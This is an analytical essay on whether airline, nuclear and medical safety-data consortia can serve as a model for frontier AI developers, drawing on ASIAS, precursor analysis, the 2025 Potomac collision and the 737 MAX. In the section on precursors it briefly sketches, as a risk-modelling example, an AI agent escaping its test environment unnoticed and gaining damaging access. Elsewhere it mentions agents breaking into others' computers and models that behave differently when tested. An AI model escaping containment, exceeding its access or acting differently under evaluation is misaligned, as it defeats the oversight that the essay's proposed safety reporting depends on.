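# Structural differences between mature safety consortia and frontier AI competition

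## Safety consortia, frontier AI and the claim that one cannot serve the other

A safety consortium is a standing arrangement in which rival firms pool safety information, usually through a body that none of them controls. Airlines, drug companies and nuclear operators all have such arrangements. Many people now propose one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The usual objection is that AI companies might fail to cooperate even if they sincerely wanted to, because the older industries had features that AI lacks. Such a difference in how industries are organized is a structural disanalogy. People disagree about whether any of these differences is serious enough to prevent the model from working for AI.

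### What a consortium does

Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* how he flew through a corner of controlled airspace by mistake. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so he thought he had been cleared to enter when he had been told to stay out. The mix-up caused no harm, but in other circumstances it could have killed people, which makes it a near miss.

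Accascina reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, and he had good reasons to. NASA cannot punish pilots and does not sell tickets, so it had no stake in blaming him. It also protected his identity through de-identification, the removal of details that show which person or firm a report came from. Prompt filing gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. In return, every pilot can read the database and the bulletins based on it. NASA acts as a trusted third party, an organisation that holds pooled data and returns results without showing any member another member's records.

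That system takes reports from individuals. A consortium of firms also collects company records, such as the data that aircraft log on every flight, and gives its members trends and warnings in exchange. Industry, labour and government groups formed the US airlines' version, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in 1997. According to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the team decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety.

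Rivals agree to share safety data partly because each of them sees too little alone. If a faulty sensor reading turns up once a year at each of ten airlines, each safety office sees a fluke, but analysts with the pooled reports have ten cases and can look for a cause. Airlines also lose little by sharing, since none of them wins passengers by keeping quiet about a bad sensor. Information that rivals can share without giving up a commercial advantage is called "pre-competitive", and a consortium depends on having enough of it.

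The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is the pooling a consortium does, from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and rests on trust. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that crosses a defined threshold, and usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage while it is still unfolding, and the affected company normally leads it.

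These activities can interfere with each other. If telling a rival about a near miss also triggers a legal duty to report it, companies will share less. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises keeping near misses and other minor events in voluntary channels. Its members have an interest in that advice because they are AI companies that such a duty would bind. The mechanism is still real, since protection from punishment is central to Accascina's account of why he filed.

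### Frontier AI and the seven claimed differences

Frontier AI competition involves a handful of very large companies. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a narrow information-sharing agreement. Chinese developers compete with them but are not members. The companies replace their best models within months and advertise each one with scores on public tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how those scores influence research and customers, and attract investment to the highest scorers. A finding about what a model can do, including dangerous things, is therefore often commercial information too, much more so than an airline's report of a bad runway approach.

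Doubters point to seven differences between this industry and the ones that already pool:

- Each new AI model can do things that earlier models could not, so lessons from last year's failures may not fit this year's product.
- Researchers, companies and governments dispute what a measure of AI risk should measure, while aviation has airworthiness standards and medicine has clinical endpoints.
- Every airline flight leaves a record in a standard form, and AI developers have no comparable stream of routine data to pool.
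- Mature industries answer to a settled regulator that says how much risk is acceptable, and frontier AI mostly does not.
- With so few firms at the frontier, a report with the name removed may still give away its author, and one refusal leaves a large hole in the pool.
- The leading developers sit in rival states, the United States and China, whose governments may see a shared safety finding as help to an adversary.
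- The catastrophes that people fear most from AI have never happened, so they have no known base rate, meaning a frequency per flight, patient, reactor-year or other unit of exposure.

### Who urges the aviation model, and who doubts it

Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, thinks AI today resembles aviation's early and more dangerous years. Companies take safety measures one by one and mostly after something has gone wrong. He wants a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with AI companies, regulators and academics in it. He also wants every AI product to have a button that sends a user's complaint to that body as well as to the company. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* had already asked for licences, standard procedures, training in teamwork and a confidential database of failures. The Federation of American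 Scientists proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, modelled partly on NASA's system.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford make a rather different argument. Many risks of frontier models depend on context and appear only once people use the models, so tests before release will miss them. Healthcare and transport face the same problem and handle it by collecting reports of adverse events after the product is in use. This case for reporting depends only on the premise that testing beforehand is not enough, which few people on either side would contest, and not on any resemblance between AI and aeroplanes.

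In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) turned this idea into a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, which cited NASA's system as a precedent. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of certain incidents, such as an AI system getting into someone else's computers without permission. They would also report some near misses and preserve the prompts, tool calls and credentials involved. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an AI agent, which monitors everything the agent does, to a flight recorder.

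SAFE copies much of the aviation design but leaves out the incentive to report. Axios noted that the draft has no formal safe harbour, a legal promise that reporting a problem will not by itself bring punishment or liability. Accascina calls the comparison with aviation sound but notes that nobody in the draft plays NASA's part. The participating organisations run the system, and governments may attend as observers. A reader who commented on the CircleID essay argued that pilots file reports because filing gives them immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to win support for offering AI companies the same protection. He added that a controller can see a stray aircraft on radar even if the pilot doesn't admit the error, whereas an AI oversight body would have only what the companies chose to tell it. Accascina granted the point but replied that a common record would still be better than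 none.

Other supporters think the obstacles are mostly technical. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, anonymising and pooling incident data is a solvable engineering problem, and much of the data should be less sensitive than reports of cyberattacks. That may hold for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, but it seems less likely to hold for half a dozen frontier developers, because any specialist could recognise their products from a description of the failure.

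Some doubters think almost none of the safety practices of aviation and medicine would transfer to AI. Those fields, they argue, are understood well enough that people can write a checklist and expect it to help, but most AI research is not. Burdensome practices that don't fit the work turn into ritual, staff learn that nothing happens when they skip a step, and the organisation ends up less careful than before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the Challenger launch, called this drift the normalisation of deviance. Even this view leaves room for a culture of reporting mistakes without blame, which is the part a consortium needs most.

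The more specific doubts correspond to the listed differences. Dave and colleagues call the analogies with aviation and clinical trials imperfect, because AI capabilities change fast and people disagree about what to measure. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams of investigators build aviation's accident records, while the public AI incident databases cover many industries and have no such teams. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and inspect for it in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, while AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. AI governance no longer rests only on voluntary commitments, but the law has developed unevenly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds mandatory incident reporting chiefly in the European Union.

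Some people fall between the camps and would borrow some parts of older safety regimes but not others. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists what makes AI awkward to regulate, including its black-box character and the sensitivity of the information, but still finds the literature on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, takes two lessons from aviation: separate reporting from liability, and keep operator, regulator and investigator apart. He finds no historical regime that would serve as a complete template. Selective borrowing looks like the most defensible position, but it leaves open which parts depend on which conditions. Most of the enthusiasts don't address that question and simply recommend that AI adopt what aviation has.

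### What a clean record can show

The fact that nothing terrible has happened yet is evidence of safety. Because the base rate is missing, we need mathematics to work out how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one trial, where a trial might be a flight, an operation or the release of a model. Suppose n trials have passed without a catastrophe. If the trials are independent and all carry the same p, the chance of such a clean run is

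(1 − p)ⁿ

Now ask how large p could be before a clean run becomes surprising. Drawing the line at 5% gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. The rule works well when n is above 30.

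If 100 frontier models were released without a catastrophe, the rule of three would exclude, at 95% confidence, only catastrophe rates above about 3% per release. This is weak assurance, because an industry with a true risk of 1% per release would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 releases without a catastrophe. A 1% risk per flight would be unacceptable in aviation. To exclude rates above one in 10,000, the industry would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe.

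Airliners have the same problem on a larger scale. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, puts the implied mean time to failure of their critical systems at more than a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate this. No manufacturer could do that, so on Downer's account engineers measured what they could, then spent decades learning from the failures their tests had missed, while taking care not to change their designs too much.

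Even the 3% figure is too favorable to AI, because model releases violate both assumptions behind it. The first is that every release has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. If p varies, a series of releases without a catastrophe limits the average p for those releases but not p for the next one. Suppose 90 of the 100 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe however they were used. Those 90 provide no evidence about stronger models, and the remaining ten rule out only rates above about 26%.

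The releases are also not independent, because developers use similar training methods and safeguards. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw shared by all 100 models determines whether every release turns out well or badly. The 100 releases then amount to a single trial, and a single clean trial excludes only rates above 95%. This does not show that the risk is high, since a true rate of one in a billion could produce the same record.

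### Counting precursors instead

Mature industries get round the shortage of accidents by counting something more common. A precursor is a recorded event or condition that tends to come before an accident and happens often enough to count. The estimate then has two factors:

accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

*Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) splits the probability of a reactor core melting into the probability of a precursor and the probability that the rest of the system then fails. This makes it possible to estimate the rate of core melts without waiting for one to happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a country's reactors produce 50 precursors a year and one precursor in 10,000 leads to a melted core, the country should expect 0.005 melted cores a year, or one every 200 years.

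The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied accident precursors in earnest since 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, writes that its analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from power plants for 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or roughly one case in 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 more precursors and estimated a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about fourteen times lower. The estimate fell because the analysts judged each precursor less likely to end in core damage, although precursors had not become scarcer. Some systems had become more reliable, plants had added protective features, and failures were less likely to occur in linked groups.

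The answer can change by an order of magnitude depending on the second factor alone, the fraction of precursors that become accidents, which cannot be calculated from even a complete count of precursors. Analysts can learn this fraction by observing many precursors and seeing how many become accidents, but that only works if accidents occur. Otherwise they need a model of how accidents happen.

The reactor analysts modelled accidents with event trees. These diagrams begin with a mishap, such as the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and branch according to whether each safety function works or fails. The analysts estimated the failure probabilities from operating records and the number of times each function had been tested or needed, and they allowed for operators correcting problems. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path,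 and adding up the chances of the paths that end in core damage gives the second factor. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of the steps that lead to it. The analysts did not need a long list of meltdowns because they knew how the plant fitted together and how often its parts broke.

Even there the method has weaknesses. Bier and Yi (1995) objected that earlier calculations treated successive failures as independent, although a main benefit of studying precursors is learning how one failure makes the next more likely. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared four ways to turn precursors into a core-damage frequency. Because the true frequency was unknown, the paper could compare the estimates only with each other and could not measure the size of their errors.

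For frontier AI, the first factor looks obtainable. An essay from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, notes that many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, and SAFE would add near misses. The second factor is much harder to estimate. There are no catastrophes to count, and an event tree would need branches such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment, nobody noticing, the agent gaining access to something that can do large-scale damage, and attempts to stop it failing. Engineers could perhaps estimate probabilities for the early branches, but the later ones depend on how a model would behave in situations that nobody has observed, and the next model may behave differently. A consortium could therefore collect ten times as many near misses without learning how likely any one of them was to lead to catastrophe.

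### Three questions for each difference

Showing that aviation has something AI lacks doesn't settle whether the lack matters, so we have to ask three questions about each of the seven differences.

One claim in this argument, that AI has no routine data, seems doubtful because the software can log every prompt and tool call. The records may well exist but lack a common format or permission to be shared.

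The nuclear precursor programme had some of its favourable conditions when it was founded and acquired others later. Sattison stresses that the law already obliged plants to report and that resident inspectors could catch any plant that didn't, so compliance was close to total from the start. Good risk models came later. The first event trees were generic, one set for each of the two main reactor types, and models built for individual plants arrived only with the analysis of events in 1994. Sceptics who compare AI's risk models with those of a present-day reactor are therefore comparing a new effort with a programme decades old, though they have a better case when they point to the missing legal duty to report.

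Even if an older industry has had a real advantage from its first day, an AI safety consortium might find a substitute for it. AI offers at least one that aviation lacks. A developer can run the same model 10,000 times in a simulated environment and count how often it takes a forbidden step. If it never does, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about 3 in 10,000 for that model in that environment, provided that the runs are independent and the model does not behave differently when tested.

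## US airline safety data: what pooling achieved and what it missed

US airlines began to cooperate on safety after a run of crashes. Between July 1994 and January 1997 they had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A ValuJet crash in May 1996 killed 110, and the crash of TWA flight 800 that July killed 230. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Later that year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, joined airlines, manufacturers and unions in forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that goal.

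For its first decade CAST had no pool of routine flight data and worked mainly from accidents. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007). The first team studied ten well-documented cases of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. It wrote out the chain of events in each case, marked what people had done wrong or failed to do, and proposed 106 remedies. Another team then assessed which of these were affordable, technically sound and quick enough to be worth doing. CAST repeated the exercise for landing accidents, loss of control and several other dangers. By October 2007 it had finished 40 of its 65 safety projects.

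That same month the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS, to pool routine data. By its own account, ASIAS started with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators, including some that fly private aircraft and helicopters. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, puts the number of founding airlines at 11, not seven.

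CAST began with accident reports that official investigators in several countries had already written, and its members had worked together for ten years before ASIAS began. An AI consortium that started by pooling near misses would begin at aviation's last step, without the accident investigations that came first.

### From the cockpit to a shared fix

A crew descending towards an airport in northern California hears a warning that the ground is too close, although the aircraft is in no danger.

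The event can leave two kinds of record. The aircraft's recorder stores digital data on what the aircraft did, which the airline collects through a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The pilot can also explain what the crew thought was happening in a report under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which lets employees tell the airline and the FAA about their own mistakes without fear of discipline or legal action.

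The airline examines its own records first and may find problems it can fix itself. It then removes anything that identifies the crew or the company and sends the rest to MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs a research centre for the FAA and acts as the trusted third party. MITRE signs an agreement with each participant on how it may store, use and pass on the data.

Making the records comparable takes a lot of work because airlines sort similar events into different categories, and pilots often mention the location only in the middle of a story. MITRE's analysts translate the reports into common terms, classify them with software and extract the locations. They can then combine the reports with radar tracks, weather records and other government data. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis.

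ASIAS finished its study of terrain warnings in 2008. The analysts worked out what was causing the false alarms and used the Californian findings to locate other places with the same problem. Pilots who hear too many false alarms become slower to believe a real one. CAST decides whether airlines or the government should act on such findings, and in 2009 it adopted its first fixes drawn from ASIAS data. Reports of nuisance alerts then fell, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

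Since 2010 ASIAS has also given each airline benchmarks for comparing its own record with the group average. Suppose an airline has 12 terrain warnings per 10,000 flights. It can't tell whether that rate is high until it learns that the others average four.

No rule requires an airline to adopt a fix from CAST, but the FAA expects airlines to assess the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and its inspectors check that they have. An airline that ignores those risks may face closer surveillance.

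### Why airlines hand over the data

Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so an airline can learn safety lessons from a rival's false terrain warnings, but it could not use the rate of those warnings to set fares or choose routes. A crash at one airline can also frighten passengers away from all of them. The accidents of the mid-1990s caused a crisis of public confidence in US air travel, and passengers could not easily tell which airlines deserved their distrust.

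CAST estimated that accident risk cost the industry an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and that its projects would cut this to $32 per flight. That would save more than $670 million a year, for a total outlay of $540 million over 13 years. CAST was estimating the value of its own work, so these figures deserve some suspicion, but the projects would still have paid for themselves if the true savings had been a fifth as large.

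The bigger worry for an airline or a pilot is that a candid report could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. Aviation deals with this through several separate promises.

Under FAA policy, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may still record the violation. The pilot must file within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. ASAP offers comparable protection to employees who report through their own airline.

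CAST forbids its members to pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. This rule binds members, but it can't stop outsiders from requesting government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress authorized the FAA in 1996 to withhold safety information that people supply voluntarily, and the agency has applied this power one programme at a time.

In October 2026 the FAA extended this protection to the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership that includes CAST and similar groups for helicopters, drones and private flying. AVweb reported that the order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about how members have carried out recommended improvements. The FAA can keep this material confidential indefinitely. It can't use the order to hide possible crimes, falsified information, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and it may still publish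 aggregated findings. The order doesn't change NASA's system.

Confidentiality has a drawback that government auditors have complained about for years. The FAA would not let its own inspectors use the confidential part of ASIAS when they oversaw airlines. In the 2013 audit, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought that access to national trends would improve their work. The FAA had promised to give its headquarters safety staff trend data in 2010 to guide inspectors, but moved the date to December 2015. When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) looked again, inspectors still had no access to national trends. This seems more secrecy than the bargain requires, since national trends don't expose any particular airline.

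### How much credit pooling deserves

According to the FAA, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This is the best-known figure in the field, and people who propose a CAST for other industries tend to have a record like this in mind.

ASIAS contributed very little to the 83% fall. The programme began in October 2007, and CAST adopted the first fixes based on ASIAS data in 2009, after the period had ended. Whatever CAST contributed came almost entirely from its older method of analysing accident reports. The FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities."

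CAST itself estimated that its safety projects had reduced risk by 73% by late 2007. Its analysts took a set of past accidents, weighted each one by severity, and judged how much each project would have reduced the chance of it. They then added up the effects of the projects that airlines and the government had put in place. Because the estimate is based on past accidents and was made by a team inside the organisation that chose the projects, it can't confirm how much of the later fall CAST caused. Some of the projects were also changes to the design of new aircraft, so CAST and new aircraft are overlapping explanations for the fall.

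By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and the latest 22 used ASIAS data. In 2014 it adopted its first measures based entirely on such data, with no accident or incident to prompt them. This is good evidence that pooling changes what airlines do, but it is harder to establish whether pooling has prevented deaths.

Fatal accidents have become too rare for a comparison between airlines in the pool and airlines outside it to work well. Suppose the outsiders had six fatal accidents in a decade and the members, with just as many flights, had three. If pooling had no effect, each accident would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. There are also hardly any outsiders left to compare, since by September 2020 the airlines in ASIAS accounted for 99% of US airline operations.

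Neither the FAA nor ASIAS offers such a comparison in its account of the programme. The studies of voluntary reporting that federal investigators cited after the 2025 Washington collision address other questions. Dy and Mott (2024) considered why voluntary reports miss many events, and Haslbeck and colleagues (2015) examined why pilots don't file them. The case for ASIAS therefore rests on a sensible mechanism and on particular fixes, such as the one to terrain warnings. That case is respectable but much weaker than the 83% figure makes it sound.

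### Prediction, always a few years off

The FAA wanted ASIAS to identify risks before they caused accidents. In 2013 the inspector general found that the program had grown to include 44 airlines, 136,000 ASAP reports and recorder data from more than nine million flights. The member airlines accounted for 95% of US airline operations.

Only 24 of the 44 airlines were sending recorder data, which covered about 41% of operations. ASIAS had no recorder data for some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured 60% to 75% of its data because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

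In its early years, ASIAS also operated without the standard stream of routine data that AI developers are said to lack. It started with the data its members could supply and was still negotiating data standards six years later.

In 2013, the FAA's plan for predictive tools extended to 2018. By 2021, the agency did not expect to fully integrate them until 2025, and the inspector general found that it still lacked a robust way to prioritise analyses. ASIAS reports that it began developing a modernised system in 2025. ASIAS had already studied the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the year of the aircraft's second fatal crash.

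### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest air accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents.

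PSA Airlines was flying the jet for American Airlines, and its crew was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the river with a ceiling of 200 feet at that point. A helicopter flying at the ceiling along the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The NTSB found that the FAA's decision to put the route so close to the approach path was part of the probable cause.

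Six weeks after the crash, Michigan Public (2025) reported figures suggesting that the risk of a collision at the airport had been high. Commercial aircraft made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time there were 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters, 85 of them very close.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) defines the 15,214 events as those in which two aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. These happened about once in every 62 takeoffs and landings. In the 85 serious events, which happened about once in every 11,000 takeoffs and landings, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

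Most of the larger group may have been routine. Controllers at the airport often let a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner take responsibility for avoiding it, and the radar data don't show when they did. The 85 are more worrying, but the radar data also can't show whether those pilots had seen each other.

Both counts are of precursors, and the other half of the precursor formula, the chance that a precursor becomes an accident, depends heavily on how a precursor is defined. Dividing the single collision by the number of encounters in the 39 months before it gives a chance of about one in 15,000 per encounter on the wide definition and one in 85 on the narrow one, a nearly 180-fold difference.

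### Many counts and no agreed measure

Price (2026) explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with its later ones. The NTSB set up a group to establish which data existed and who could see them. The NTSB's final report includes the following counts for the area around the airport.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Number |
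|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS analysis of radar data | Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| ASIAS analysis of radar data | Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 |
| A separate FAA radar system | Encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 |
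| Airliners' recorders | Automatic commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 |
| NASA's reporting system | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
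| The Army's near-miss reports | Near misses of any kind | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 |

The 85 radar events and the 85 pilots' reports are separate counts that happen to match. The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Congressional Response Letter to NTSB Preliminary Report* wrongly treats all 15,214 events as cases in which an airliner's collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb or descend. The airliners' recorders logged 78 such commands triggered by helicopters over roughly the same period, so the letter overstated the number by a factor of nearly 200.

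The rate of those commands, called resolution advisories, also looked reassuring near Washington. Airliners there received 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and Washington ranked 114th of 257 airports. A safety analyst using this measure to choose an airport to study would probably have chosen another one.

Homendy's testimony to Congress as NTSB chairwoman, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, helps explain the low rate. The collision avoidance system gives no resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because designers wanted to avoid false alarms near runways. The rate therefore left out the part of the approach where helicopters on Route 4 came closest. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds earlier but never received a command to climb.

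The same kind of data had helped solve a problem in Denver, where aircraft landing on two parallel runways kept setting off resolution advisories. ASIAS analysts helped a team from the FAA and the industry assess the risk, and in 2022, after a decade, the airport adopted an approach path angled slightly away from the neighbouring runway. The Denver problem showed up in the pooled data because the arriving aircraft set off alerts. In Washington, the most dangerous encounters happened below the height at which the alerts stopped, and many of the helicopters belonged to an organisation outside the pool.

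### The Army, the airline and the FAA

Military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the crash. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data, or collect flight data from its own helicopters for safety. Defense Department policy required the Army to have a programme like the airlines' FOQA, but an Army official testified that the Pentagon had declined to pay for one.

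Such a programme could have detected helicopters flying above the altitude limit on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened. FAA radar data covered 523 helicopter flights there, and 260 of them exceeded the limit at least once. Army safety officers did not know this.

They did not hear it from their pilots either. The brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. Investigators found little sign that fear of punishment was the reason, and front-line personnel said they felt comfortable raising concerns. Homendy pointed to other reasons pilots give in the research literature for not reporting, such as the effort of filing a report and the belief that nothing will change. Company safety officers in the brigade did most of the paperwork and spent much of their time on ground safety and occupational health.

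This matters for AI proposals that assume a safe harbour is all that reporting lacks. Protection from punishment may be necessary, but the Army's pilots had a fairly forgiving climate and still reported nothing. An AI developer's engineers could do the same if reporting were tedious and nobody ever responded.

PSA Airlines belonged to ASIAS. It reviewed its pilots' reports and its aircraft's recorded alerts, often several months late, but could not see the radar data on how close helicopters were coming to airliners. The helicopter operators generally knew even less. An alert sounds only in an aircraft that carries the equipment, so a helicopter crew could set one off in an airliner and never learn of it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after it learned of such alerts.

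The FAA had access to nearly all the data. Its radar software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule. They also had no objective definition of "too close", so two reviewers could disagree about the same encounter. ASIAS was not monitoring close encounters, though it could have used the radar data on them.

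Aviation had long since settled many questions of measurement, but it had no standard measure for how close an airliner and a helicopter could safely come. Without one, people could not compare airports or track the trend at a single airport. CAST and ASIAS had still done useful work on other dangers for years. Disagreement over how to measure a danger therefore seems to weaken a consortium's work on that danger, and need not rule out an AI consortium altogether.

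Controllers and pilots had noticed the risk without statistics. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group and proposed, without success, moving or removing that part of Route 4. They then asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused, saying hotspots were for ground movements. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA's reporting system that a helicopter was about 300 feet below the plane during an approach to another runway. Controllers had given no warning, and the pilot suggested better separation between helicopters and planes.

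The airline side of the reporting system had done much of what its designers hoped. Pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports a year on close calls with helicopters, while radar recorded about 26 of the closest encounters a year. The two sets may not describe the same events, but pilots were evidently reporting close calls. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had many opportunities to identify the danger but failed to recognise and reduce it. Some of that organisation's staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

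In November 2026 a committee requested by Congress reached a similar conclusion in the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. It found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information and had often corrected breaches of procedure without looking for their causes. The Army's risk assessment for the fatal flight did not explicitly list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. Some of the dangers around the airport remained almost two years later. The committee will examine records of close calls involving military aircraft in a second report.

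The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of where such encounters happen. It also wants the Army to start monitoring data from its helicopters' flights. The FAA could build much of the database without relying on reports from airlines or military units, because radar tracks an aircraft whether or not its operator belongs to ASIAS. Radar data let investigators reconstruct what Army helicopters had been doing even though the Army had no reports. An AI consortium would have no comparable independent record of what a developer outside it was doing.

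## The Boeing 737 MAX: a new design and two rival manufacturers

Boeing added a new flight-control function to a familiar airliner, the 737, and two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The case is a good test of the sceptics' claim that pooling works in aviation because aircraft change slowly.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the thirteenth model in the line. In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put bigger engines on the 737. This account comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

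### An old sensor with a new job

The 737 sits low to the ground, so the new engines would not fit under the wings where the old ones had hung. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the aircraft drops. In a test manoeuvre required for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

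Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor near the nose registered a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly, and it could do so repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull up.

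People in aviation already knew that the sensor could fail. In a 2019 story that the committee cites, CNN counted 216 reports to the FAA about the problem. On earlier 737s, which had no MCAS, a bad reading could confuse the crew but could not set off this chain of events. Analysts with decades of records from those aircraft could have estimated how often the sensor failed, but they would have badly underestimated how likely a failure was to end in a crash on the MAX, because Boeing had changed how the aircraft responded to it.

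Experience with earlier 737s could also mislead the pilots. Those planes had a system called speed trim, which moves the stabilizer too, but more slowly than MCAS. Indonesian investigators thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim.

Boeing made a similar mistake about pilots. FAA guidance suggested that a crew should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't, within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the episode in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA. *Aerospace America* reported in *Lawmakers press Muilenburg about Boeing's role in certification of 737 MAX jets* that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had also left out the sensor failure, which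 would have set off many other cockpit alerts.

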